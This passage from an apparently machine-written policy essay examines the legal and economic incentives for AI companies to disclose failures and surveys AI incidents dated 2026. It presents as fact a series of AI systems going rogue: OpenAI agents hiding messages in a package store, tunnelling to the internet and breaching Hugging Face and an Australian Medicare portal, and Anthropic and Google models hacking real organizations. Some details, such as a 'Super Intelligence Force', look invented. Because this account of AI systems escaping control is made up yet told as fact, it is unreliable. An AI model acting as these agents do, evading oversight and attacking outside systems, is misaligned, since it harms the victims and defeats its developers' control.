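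Sometimes, though, an agency also wants the lawyers' work. Prosecutors in the Cruise case listed the company's sharing of privileged documents under a "limited waiver" among their reasons for settling. A company that does this may get leniency from prosecutors, but private plaintiffs can then demand the same documents.

### How Capital One lost its breach report

A separate protection, called *work product*, covers documents that a company or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Capital One relied on it after a 2019 data breach that exposed the information of 106 million applicants (Privacy World, 2020).

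The bank already had a contract with Mandiant, a cybersecurity firm, for help with incidents. After the breach, the bank hired a law firm, and all three signed a new agreement. Mandiant would do the same kinds of work on the same payment terms, but would take direction from the lawyers and deliver its report to them. The report later went to about 50 employees, the board, an accountant and four regulators. Customers suing the bank asked for a copy.

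A federal judge in the Eastern District of Virginia ordered Capital One to produce a consultant's report on its data breach in *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation* (2020). To protect the report from disclosure, the bank had to show both that it expected to be sued and that the report would have been substantially different without the prospect of litigation. It couldn't show the second, because the consultant's contracts from before and after the breach described virtually the same work. The judge treated the report's wide distribution as further evidence that the bank needed it for ordinary business and regulatory reasons. He did not decide whether sending it to regulators would have waived the protection anyway.

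Capital One complained that the ruling would discourage companies from keeping an investigator on call. The judge replied that a company could use a different firm, a different scope of work or a separate team for the lawyers' investigation. Courts had protected breach reports in other cases, including one involving Target, which had run a separate, unprivileged investigation into how its breach happened.

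Hoefer notes that the federal practices of October 2026 recommend that AI developers analyze the root cause of each control incident and prepare an after-action report. A developer that does this every time will find it hard to argue that it wrote any particular report because of a lawsuit. It can run a second investigation for its lawyers, but plaintiffs will probably be able to obtain the first one, which is more useful to engineers.

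### Later repairs and public records

Federal Rule of Evidence 407 is meant to let companies make repairs without fear of looking guilty. If the company with the buying agent changes its software after the supplier loses money, the supplier can't use the change to prove negligence or a defect. The supplier can use it for other purposes, such as showing that a fix was feasible if the company denies that it was.

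The rule protects much less of an AI failure report than it first appears to:

- It covers repairs made after the harm. A repair that follows a near-miss but comes before the accident gets no protection.
- Several federal appeals courts have held that it covers the repair and not the investigation that led to it. The company might keep out the new software while the jury reads the analysis of what was wrong with the old version.
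- It applies in federal court, and the suits over the Hugging Face breach are in state court. California has a similar rule, but the state's supreme court held in 1974 that it doesn't apply to strict product liability, which makes a seller liable for a defective product even if it was careful.

A company may also worry that a journalist or competitor will get its report through the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request federal records. The act exempts confidential commercial information. In 1992 the federal appeals court in Washington let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withhold safety reports that an industry group had submitted voluntarily, as long as the group didn't customarily release such material to the public. In 2019 the Supreme Court also read the exemption broadly, holding that information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government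 has given an assurance of privacy. An AI company would therefore be wise to mark its report confidential and get that assurance in writing before sending it.

The exemption covers only public requests. It doesn't stop the agency from passing the report to a law enforcement office, and Congress can still demand it. A plaintiff can also ask for the company's copy in discovery, and a judge will often order the company to produce it, though the judge may limit who sees it. Some statutes give stronger protection to particular kinds of reports.

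### Why companies avoid writing failures down

Sean McGregor began building the AI Incident Database in 2018, hoping that companies would contribute to a shared record of failures. Eight years later, they mostly hadn't. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) attributes this to how close documenting harm is to documenting liability. A person suing for damages must establish a harm, and an incident record describes one. A good record also explains the cause. An engineer who writes one is therefore documenting part of what a future plaintiff would need to prove, and the plaintiff may be able to obtain the record through discovery. McGregor argues that, as a result, the companies best able to understand AI failures are also the most reluctant to document them.

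He advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements. He also notes that many companies already keep "incident analogues", such as bug reports and user complaints, which serve some of the same purposes without mentioning harm.

Liability probably explains part of companies' reluctance to report failures, but we can't tell how much from McGregor's evidence, because fear of embarrassment and of helping competitors would also keep them from reporting. His remedies protect companies less than they appear to. A plaintiff can demand a bug report as easily as an incident report, and the Capital One ruling suggests that involving lawyers won't protect an investigation the company needed anyway.

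Staying silent is also riskier than the argument implies if the failure later comes out. The system logs and engineers' messages exist whether or not anyone writes a report. A company that deletes them when it expects a lawsuit risks penalties from the court, and its former employees can still testify. Plaintiffs can then accuse the company of concealment as well, which is often easier for a jury to understand than the original claim. Alphabet paid $350 million over a bug it had kept quiet about, and the New Mexico jury heard that Meta had hidden what it knew.

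These cases are a biased sample, however, because nobody can count the failures that companies concealed successfully. They show that a failed concealment is expensive, but not how often concealment fails. Most of the companies also did more than stay silent. Cruise filed a misleading report, and Alphabet gave investors a misleading picture of its risks. A company is in a much better legal position if it has no duty to disclose a failure and has said nothing that the failure contradicts. Few leading AI developers are in that position, because they have published so many promises about their safeguards.

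In a near-miss where the buying agent's five orders never went out, the supplier has lost nothing and has no claim for damages. The report creates legal risk only if something similar happens later, when a plaintiff can use it to show that the company had been warned. That risk is greatest if the company reported the near-miss but didn't fix the cause. A company that promptly fixed the cause can use the same report to show that it took reasonable care.

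### Where the law on AI is unsettled

Courts have not settled whether AI software is a product. If it is, a plaintiff can often sue under strict liability, without proving that the company was careless. What the company knew would then matter less for a defective-design claim, though it would still affect punitive damages. The report's technical description of how the software worked and failed would matter more, and might hurt the company even if it looked harmless.

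Plaintiffs are preparing for courts to decide either way on whether AI is a product. The complaint in *Michael Lines v. OpenAI* (2026), filed in San Francisco, pleads defective design and failure to warn under both strict liability and negligence. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed insofar as they concerned defects in the app and not the ideas it expressed. The case settled, so no appeals court reviewed that distinction. Robin Feldman, a law professor at UC Law San Francisco, told the Daily Journal that the core question is whether AI models are more like libraries or like active advisers. She expects courts to weigh an alleged defect against what fixing it would do to the product.

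The other open question is who is legally responsible when an agent acts without instructions. A California law that took effect in January 2026 resolved part of this. Under the law, a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" the AI can't argue in its defense that the system "autonomously caused the harm", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that something else caused it.

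That law removes an excuse, but plaintiffs must still prove the state of mind that some claims require. LASST accuses OpenAI of violating California's computer crime statute, which applies to people who access a system "knowingly and without permission". An agent's decision to break into a server doesn't obviously mean anybody at OpenAI knew about it. LASST therefore alleges that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

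The timeline could decide that dispute. According to Bonta, OpenAI claims it realized it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. He alleges that in the preceding weeks the company "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. Missing a sign may be negligent, but ignoring one looks more like willful blindness. A candid incident report would record which alerts went off and who saw them, so it could clear the company of the more serious charge or prove it.

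The question is even less settled outside California. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Anthropic's own warning that liability for autonomous AI remains unsettled. Even California's law doesn't determine how a developer and its customer should divide liability. If the company with the spending cap had bought its agent from a developer, it might report that the agent had ignored a clear limit, which would help it blame the developer. The developer might respond with its own report that it had warned customers to check total spending, and the supplier's lawyer could use both reports.

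## Deciding whether to report, with a worked example

A company that does not disclose a failure avoids the risks of reporting it, but may still pay a fine and damages if someone else exposes the failure. Its lawyers therefore have to compare the likely cost of reporting with the likely cost of not reporting.

### The theory of self-reporting

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) sets out the basic comparison between confessing a violation and staying silent. In its simplest model, an agency checks people at random, each with probability *p*. A violator who stays silent pays a penalty *s* if the agency checks them, or *p* × *s* on average. A violator who confesses pays a penalty *r* for certain, and the agency doesn't check them. Confessing makes sense if *r* is no more than *p* × *s*.

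If the full penalty is $10 million and the agency catches 30% of silent violators, silence costs $3 million on average. A violator will confess if the penalty for confessing is $3 million or less. The discount has to be larger when detection is less likely. Kaplow and Shavell conclude that the less evidence the police have when a person confesses, the larger the reduction should be.

In this model, a 70% discount doesn't weaken deterrence. Someone deciding whether to break the rule expects to pay $3 million with or without the option of confessing, so the same people break it. The agency saves money because it only has to check the people who haven't confessed. Violators who dislike risk also benefit, because they pay a fixed amount instead of risking the full penalty. If the agency waived the whole penalty, violators would still confess, but breaking the rule would cost them nothing.

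These results depend on the agency continuing to look for violations. If it cuts its inspection staff because so many reports are arriving, *p* falls and companies have less reason to report.

Processing reports also has to be fairly cheap. At a 30% detection rate, the agency avoids three investigations for every ten confessions, but it has to process seven cases it would otherwise have missed. By Kaplow and Shavell's formula, the agency saves money only if processing a case costs less than about 43% of what an investigation costs. That seems likely for a serious AI incident, which could take investigators weeks to reconstruct from logs, but less likely for hundreds of minor near-misses.

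A violator might also confess to something less serious than what happened. In Kaplow and Shavell's longer version of the model, the agency most often checks people who admit nothing and never checks those who admit the worst violation, because they have nothing left to hide. An AI regulator following this rule would audit a company that reports only near-misses more often than one that reports a major breach. The rule makes sense for catching liars, but an agency that wants to prevent the next breach also needs to know why the last one happened, so it has good reason to investigate an honest report of a serious failure.

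Real violators often stay silent. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that the discount for reporting may be too small, that some people underestimate the penalty or don't realize they broke a rule, and that others know their violation is unusually hard to detect. AI developers are often in that last position when a failure stays on their own servers.

### Adding lawsuits to the calculation

Kaplow and Shavell's model covers only public penalties. An AI company also has to consider private lawsuits, which an agency can't prevent by waiving a fine.

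Suppose a developer's agent has damaged several businesses' computer systems, and nobody has yet connected the damage to the developer. The figures here are invented. The developer faces a $10 million fine and $40 million in damages. If it stays silent, there is a 30% chance that both the regulator and the businesses find out, in which case it pays both.

| What the developer does | Expected fine | Expected damages | Average total |
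|---|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | 30% of $10 million = $3 million | 30% of $40 million = $12 million | $15 million |
| Reports publicly; agency waives the fine | $0 | $40 million | $40 million |
| Reports confidentially; no waiver | $10 million | $12 million | $22 million |
| Reports confidentially; agency waives the fine | $0 | $12 million | $12 million |

The confidential rows assume that the businesses are no more likely to learn of the failure than if the developer had said nothing.

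Only the confidential report with a waiver costs the developer less than silence. Waiving the fine isn't enough to get a public report, because the developer would still pay $25 million more than if it kept quiet. The agency could instead make silence more expensive, but it would have to raise the fine for a company it catches from $10 million to about $93 million.

Confidentiality without a waiver also fails to make reporting the better choice, whatever the size of the damages. The expected damages are the same whether the developer reports confidentially or stays silent, so the choice depends only on the fine, and a certain fine is worse than a 30% chance of the same fine.

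The winning option saves the developer only $3 million. That saving disappears if the report increases the businesses' chance of finding out from 30% to 37.5%, because expected damages then reach $15 million. The report could leak, or the agency could pass it to a state attorney general. The developer's lawyers may well think these possibilities add more than 7.5 percentage points to the risk.

The waiver also slightly weakens deterrence, since a failure now costs the developer $12 million on average instead of $15 million. The agency could fix this by charging a reduced fine of $3 million, but then the developer would save nothing by reporting, and even a small risk of a leak would stop it from doing so. In practice, an agency that wants reports has to let companies save some money by reporting, at the expense of some deterrence.

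Under either confidential option, the businesses have a 70% chance of never learning who damaged their systems, even though a federal agency knows.

### When discovery is more or less likely

If the chance of discovery after silence rises to 90%, silence costs $45 million on average. A public report with the fine waived still costs $40 million, so the developer would save money by reporting. The two options cost the same at 80%. Better detection can therefore lead a developer to report publicly when it would otherwise report only in confidence.

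Detection and legal protection can both get the developer to report, but detection gives it much more reason to prevent the failure in the first place. A developer that expects to report publicly faces a $40 million bill for a failure, while one that can report confidentially with a waiver expects to pay $12 million. Victims are also much more likely to be paid when the report is public. The disadvantage of detection is that it requires investigators and access to evidence.

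Now suppose the failure is well hidden and the chance of discovery is only 5%. Silence costs $2.5 million, and a confidential report with a waiver costs $2 million. Reporting saves the developer $500,000, but the legal fees for preparing the report could easily use that up. In general, the saving from a protected report is the fine multiplied by the chance of discovery. A waiver therefore gives companies the least incentive to report the failures that outsiders are least likely to find, which are the ones the government most depends on companies to disclose.

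For a control incident that harmed nobody, the fine and damages may both be close to zero. Under the formula, the company then has almost no reason either to report or to stay silent, so the decision depends on factors the formula leaves out.

### Lessons that rivals get for free

A report helps other companies avoid the same failure at no cost to them. Suppose the developer reports confidentially without a waiver, and the agency passes on the technical lesson without naming the developer. If the lesson saves each of five rivals $2 million (another invented figure), they gain $10 million between them, while the developer pays $7 million more than it would have by staying silent. The industry as a whole comes out ahead, but each company would prefer that another one report, which economists call a free-rider problem.

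The developer may also worry about revealing how its technology works. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents involving AI agents, warns that concern about exposing intellectual property can lead to under-reporting. It cites the difficulty of verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention as an example. The paper suggests varying the detail in a report depending on whether it is for the public, people trying to reproduce the failure, or a court. This would help protect trade secrets, though the most detailed version would also be the most useful to other developers.

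Another solution is to share only with companies that share in return. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the forum's members agreed in March 2025 to exchange information about weaknesses in their models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities. Recipients can use the information only for safety and security. The forum says the exchange led to concrete improvements in its first year, but doesn't describe them.

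This arrangement makes free-riding harder within the group, but it doesn't give the government any information. In May 2026, the forum was still exploring ways to share information with government partners. It warns that companies will limit what they share if taking part can trigger a legal duty to report. That is probably true, although the forum's members have an interest in keeping reporting laws narrow.

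*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a paper from the think tank IAPS, proposes that developers could pay a bond before joining a reporting scheme and get it back gradually if they participate in good faith. In the invented example, the bond would have to offset the extra $7 million that a confidential report costs without a waiver. Because the scheme can keep the money only if it discovers that the developer withheld a report, a 30% chance of discovery means the developer would have to stand to lose more than about $23 million. A bond can strengthen the incentive to report, but like a fine, it works poorly when a withheld report is unlikely to be discovered.

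### Reputation, investors and staff

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that candor can make a company look more dangerous than its silent rivals. Its example is Anthropic's disclosure of a safety test of its model Claude Opus 4. When testers' prompts encouraged it to take initiative, the model often tried to contact the police or journalists about serious misconduct by users. Anthropic drew criticism for this, but later tests found that several other leading models sometimes behaved the same way.

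A customer comparing two AI agents could make this mistake too, by choosing the one whose maker has never reported a failure. A more experienced customer might conclude that that maker isn't looking for failures or isn't admitting them. Admitting failures therefore helps a maker's reputation only if customers know that failures are common across the industry. They have more reason to believe that now than before the Hugging Face breach.

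Insurance can make companies less inclined to report failures. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, argues that insurers and policyholders sometimes prefer to limit liability by hiring lawyers rather than safety engineers, and that companies then hide what their investigators find. The paper says this has happened in cyber insurance and that there is no reason for AI to be different. It recommends making anonymous reports easy to file and giving companies something in return, such as bulletins on trends and good practice.

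Investors can give a company reasons both to disclose a failure and to stay quiet about it. Disclosure may lower the share price, but people buying shares also want to know that managers are in control. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for regulation and independent testing of AI. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported that the companies were presenting themselves as cautious market leaders just when they needed fresh capital before selling shares to the public. Experts and former government evaluators said the companies also seemed to want public favor and influence over their own safety rules. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years.

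The story is weaker evidence about failure reports than it might seem. A company that warns that future AI could be catastrophic isn't admitting it did anything wrong, and it faces little legal risk from the warning. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of existential risk draws attention away from the harms AI causes today. A company could therefore appear very open about danger in general while saying little about its own incidents.

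OpenAI's disclosure of six incidents that September is a more relevant example. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, quote Kai Chen, a research lead at the company, as hoping that the disclosure "helps inform shared standards and regulations". OpenAI also gave itself six business days to publish a simple case, 12 for one that needs a minor investigation, and longer for complex cases, which usually involve other organizations. A regulator that later writes its own rule may start from these deadlines because they already exist. The chance to influence that rule gives a leading developer a reason to disclose early. A smaller company is less likely to influence the rules, so it gains less from going first.

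A company that prefers silence can't count on its employees to keep quiet. If ten people know about a failure, and each independently has a 5% chance of telling a journalist or an agency, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. That alone is higher than the 30% in the worked example. OpenAI's process lets any employee flag a suspected incident and appeal to senior leadership if colleagues decide against disclosing it. This also helps the company, because employees whose concerns are heard internally have less reason to take them to a journalist or an agency.

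Companies can also underestimate the press. Fischer and Presta write that Google waited nearly two months to say publicly that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and said so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

### Whether voluntary sharing will last

Egan and colleagues expect companies to share less with the government as transparency becomes worse for business. When dangerous capabilities were hypothetical, a developer gave up almost nothing by promising to report them. Once a model has such a capability, reporting it may commit the developer to costly safeguards or a delayed release while its competitors carry on. Egan and colleagues write that lawyers had reportedly advised one leading developer not to work with the government on testing for chemical, biological, nuclear and similar dangers, because of the potential liability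 and regulation.

They also found that sharing was already uneven. OpenAI and Anthropic regularly gave government testers early access to their models, but the documents that Google and xAI published with their latest models didn't mention sharing information with the government. Google had promised in 2024 to report publicly on its models' capabilities, but when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro the following year, it took three weeks to publish a brief description and more than a month to publish a fuller safety evaluation.

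Egan and colleagues recommend that the government plan for mandatory information sharing in case voluntary sharing fails. They also suggest that it explore liability protections as an incentive. In the worked example, those protections would lower the cost of reporting, and a legal duty would add a penalty for not reporting.

There is a reasonable case against their prediction, because all developers lose if one company's disaster turns the public against AI. Egan and colleagues point out that the US stopped approving new nuclear reactors for more than 30 years after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, even though nobody died at Three Mile Island. A leading developer has the most to lose from a similar reaction, so it has a strong interest in helping its rivals avoid accidents. Candor can also win over customers and regulators. But these benefits depend on other people noticing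 and believing the disclosure, and a confidential report to an agency earns the company little public credit.

Events since November 2025 don't settle the question. OpenAI published more about its failures in autumn 2026 than Egan and colleagues' argument would suggest, but it did so after the Hugging Face breach had prompted governments and journalists to look for more incidents, which made silence riskier. The worked example predicts more disclosure under those conditions even if companies have become no more willing to share. A harder test will come if public attention fades and a developer finds a serious failure that nobody else is likely to discover.

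## What AI companies have disclosed, to whom and how late

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each acknowledged that their models had misused real organizations' computer systems during tests or internal work. No federal safe harbor protected them, and in most cases it isn't clear that any US law required a report. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* points out that policymakers depended on voluntary disclosure for what they learned about the best-known case.

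### The cases of 2026

The dates in this table come mostly from the companies and from the organizations affected.

| Case | When it happened | Company detected it | Company told those affected | Company told a government | Public learned of it | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents breach Hugging Face | July 10–13 | July 19–20 | July 20 | EU's AI Office, date unclear | July 16; OpenAI's role July 21 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
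| OpenAI's agent breaches Australia's Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 | September 10 | By September 24 | Australian government |
| Anthropic's model files 20 US visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Late September | October 8 | October 8 | October 9 | US officials, speaking to Axios |
| Anthropic's model sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 or 8 | October 7 or 8 | By October 9 | Philadelphia police, then Anthropic |
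| Anthropic's models breach three organizations | Earliest in April | July 24 | July 27 | Unclear | July 30 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's model breaches a fourth organization | January | August | By September 9 | Unclear | September 9 | Anthropic |
| Google's model enters three companies' websites | May | Unclear | By September 18 | Unclear | September 18 | *The Wall Street Journal* |
| Anthropic's model misbehaves in a UK government test | Unclear | The government tester detected it | Unclear | The government ran the test | August 4 | UK AI Security Institute |
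| OpenAI's 19 published cases | Mostly May and June | Varies | Varies | Varies | By October 16 | Mostly OpenAI |

The last row may overlap with the others. It uses a count from *Fortune*'s October 2026 story *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

Hugging Face publicly disclosed a breach of its systems in mid-July, before anyone knew who had attacked it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) informed users and said the company had reported the breach to law enforcement. OpenAI disclosed five days later that its models were behind the breach, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

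OpenAI's technical report describes how the two companies made the connection. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19, agents attacking OpenAI's internal network set off an alarm. The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server.

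OpenAI was therefore unlikely to keep its role secret. Its chance of discovery was close to 100%, and in the earlier worked example, a company in that position saves money by disclosing first. The case is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with a failure that nobody else could trace.

Anthropic's cases are better evidence of willingness to disclose, because the company could probably have kept quiet about all of them for a long time. The Philadelphia police had flagged the false tip as spam and never passed it to investigators. The State Department hadn't processed any of the visa applications, an official told Curi and colleagues. When Anthropic contacted the organizations its models had breached, the two it could reach hadn't noticed anything, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In one of those breaches, a model got into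 a database with several hundred rows of real data.

### Late detection

The Philadelphia police department complained of a "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic: Claude Sent Philadelphia Police False Murder Tip* (2026). Most of that delay was in detection rather than reporting, because it came before Anthropic knew about the tip.

| Case | From event to detection | From detection to telling those affected |
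|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Up to 10 days | Within a day or so |
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days |
| False police tip | 72 days | 9 or 10 days |
| Visa applications | Roughly one to two months for most, over four for the first | About two weeks |
| Anthropic's first three breaches | Three months or so for the earliest | 3 days |
| Anthropic's fourth breach | About seven months | Less than six weeks |

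Legal deadlines usually start when a company discovers a failure, so they affect only the last column. A developer that reads its logs twice a year could meet a three-day deadline every time and still tell victims months after the event. Protection from liability has a similar limit, because a company can't report what it hasn't found. It might still help indirectly by making companies less afraid to look for failures.

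OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to begin a review two days later, on July 23. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet and found the first three breaches within a day. It had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing contractor, Irregular, had left the connection open. The evidence had been in Anthropic's records for up to three months.

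The review also missed a breach from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had skipped some transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff came across these transcripts in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator, and found the breach. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for closer review by Claude, which found no other breaches as serious.

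Less serious behavior took longer to find. The false tip dated from July, but Anthropic didn't discover it until the end of September. The model responsible, Claude Haiku 4.5, was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in or making purchases, but not submitting forms. A search for hacking could easily miss a model filling in a public form.

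OpenAI had clues well before July 19. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs the events from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. In May, agents began leaving messages for one another in Artifactory, a system that stores software packages. By the end of May, they were using it to reach the internet indirectly. On July 4, their activity overloaded the system and caused an outage. OpenAI revoked the compromised credentials, deleted the messages and fixed the flaw the agents had used. Six days later, agents found the Hugging Face credentials and the intrusion began.

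*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. On July 4, its engineers seem to have treated the problem as a broken server, not as agents escaping their limits. So when OpenAI "detected" the failure depends on whether detection means seeing the evidence or understanding it.

Outsiders usually have to rely on the company for either date. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar asked again whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unusual activity before July 23, a question it said the company hadn't addressed. The letter also asked whether anyone had collected network logs and who was supposed to review them. If someone did notice unusual activity before July 23, some of the apparent delay in detection was actually a delay in disclosure.

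### Late disclosure

The Medicare case is the clearest example of a company knowing about a failure but taking weeks to tell the victim. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timeline using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

An OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. It retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team documented the breach by August 12, after a review covering billions of test and training runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on September 10.

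The email arrived at 2:42 a.m. at an address for cybersecurity tips from the public. In it, OpenAI told the agency that a model had "identified a way to make the server carry out instructions" and had read internal files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, and it offered a briefing. The agency's staff opened the message the following afternoon and did not confirm the flaw until September 15. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard about it nine days after the email.

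Both sides contributed to that delay. OpenAI took at least four weeks to report a breach of a foreign government's computers, and it used the same channel that hobbyists use to report bugs. The Australian government then took more than a week to pass the report to the officials in charge. A company can truthfully say that it notified a government on a certain date even if no official with authority over the problem knew until much later.

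*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Australia then made the breach public itself. Officials had worried that OpenAI would announce it first. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the hack in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the slow disclosure. The agent may also have compromised three other government systems, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026).

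In May, Google's Gemini model entered the websites of three real companies during a test conducted by Irregular, a contractor that Anthropic also used. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that the model guessed passwords in one case and used exposed credentials in the other two. Google told the affected companies but not the public, and confirmed the episode on September 18, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it. The company said it hadn't disclosed the episode because it was a case of "mistaken identity", not a misaligned model, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026).

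Anthropic's failures were very similar. Both companies' models had unintended internet access, and in both cases Irregular had invented a target whose name matched a real web address. Anthropic also thought its breaches were closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, but it made them public six days after finding them.

Google says its model stopped each time it identified the target as real, whereas one of Anthropic's models identified its target as a real company and continued the attack. This difference may justify a shorter announcement from Google, but it is harder to see how it justifies none, since a misconfigured test can harm a stranger's website whether or not the model identifies it as real. Other developers using the same contractor could also have learned from Google's case.

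OpenAI took longer to publish accounts of its 19 cases. Most of the events happened in May or June, and OpenAI published its first batch of six in September. The deadlines it adopted that month, described earlier, should speed up publication of the cases it chooses to publish, but they don't help if its staff take months to find a case.

The list is also incomplete, with far fewer entries than the 80-plus losses of control that OpenAI admitted to California's attorney general. The two figures may be based on different definitions, and some events may have been trivial, but the gap suggests that most of the failures OpenAI knew about hadn't appeared on its public list by mid-October.

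### Which cases reached a US federal agency

Anthropic's October disclosures are the only clear cases of a company reporting its own AI failures to the federal government. Anthropic contacted the State Department about the visa applications on October 8 and contacted the Super Intelligence Force the next day.

The cases on which Anthropic briefed the White House also involved state and local websites, including the Philadelphia police website that received the false tip. In another case, a model took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to search a database without paying the fee. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police directly. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) gives the date as October 7, while Anthropic gives it as October 8.

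Much less is clear about disclosure to governments when the victim was a private company. Hugging Face told law enforcement about the July breach, and may have told a federal agency. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office, but it's unclear when it first told any US agency. In its July 30 account, Anthropic says it notified Irregular, the three organizations and the public software registry to which a model had uploaded malware, but it doesn't mention a government.

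These companies may have told federal officials privately. Several have agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of NIST that tests AI models, and a confidential report to its staff would leave no public record. But the public evidence suggests that the State Department learned of a failure because it owned the website, not because Anthropic thought a federal agency should know.

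The UK government discovered one failure through its own testing. Its AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise, with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. The institute published its findings on August 4, and Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) in October. A government that runs its own tests has its own logs, but its tests can also cause the incident.

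### Crash reports and the Cruise case

Two federal agencies, one of them the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, have collected mandatory reports of AI failures for years. Their experience shows what can go wrong even when companies report.

On the night of October 2, 2023, a Cruise robotaxi crashed in San Francisco and dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet. The pedestrian survived with serious injuries.

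Cruise later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how it had dealt with regulators. The firm found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day. Cruise planned to play the video in those meetings and let officials see for themselves what had happened. When a bad internet connection interfered with the video, nobody from Cruise described what the officials might have missed. The company also showed reporters footage that ended before the dragging.

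Cruise's two written reports to the federal safety agency also left out the dragging, the part of the accident that its software had made worse and that engineers at other companies most needed to know about.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another government agency and then had to ask Cruise for the full video. Cruise disputed this and said it had shown the department the whole thing at the first meeting. The penalties came over the next 13 months:

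| Date | Authority | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | California Department of Motor Vehicles | Suspension of Cruise's driverless permits |
| 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 |
| September 2024 | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | $1.5 million, plus at least two years of closer supervision |
| November 2024 | Federal prosecutors | $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement |

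Cruise's fines come to about $2.1 million, which is small for a company owned by General Motors, and its other losses were far larger. Its chief executive resigned in November 2023, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff the following month. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. No one can say how much of this Cruise would have avoided by filing an honest report. The state suspended the permits partly because it considered the cars unsafe, and General Motors said it withdrew because of the cost of the business and growing competition.

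Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise had hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that the evidence did not establish that Cruise had meant to mislead regulators. The firm blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an adversarial attitude toward officials. Its conclusion is hard to reconcile with the intent Cruise admitted to prosecutors ten months later. Agencies should therefore be cautious about relying on a company's own inquiry into why its report was wrong.

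In August 2025 the safety agency opened an inquiry into Tesla because the company had filed numerous crash reports months after the crashes, although the rules required them within days. Tesla attributed the delay to a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. Tesla has also asked the agency to withhold its written descriptions of crashes as confidential business information, so the public can often see that a crash happened but not how.

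In both cases the agency could check the reports against other evidence. A crash on a public street usually leaves witnesses, a police report or an insurance claim, and Cruise's omission came out within weeks because there was a video and more than one agency was asking. An AI agent that escapes from a private test may leave no evidence outside the developer's own logs. If OpenAI had left the most embarrassing detail out of its account of a contained escape, no other agency would have had evidence of the omission.

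### Reports on AI medical devices

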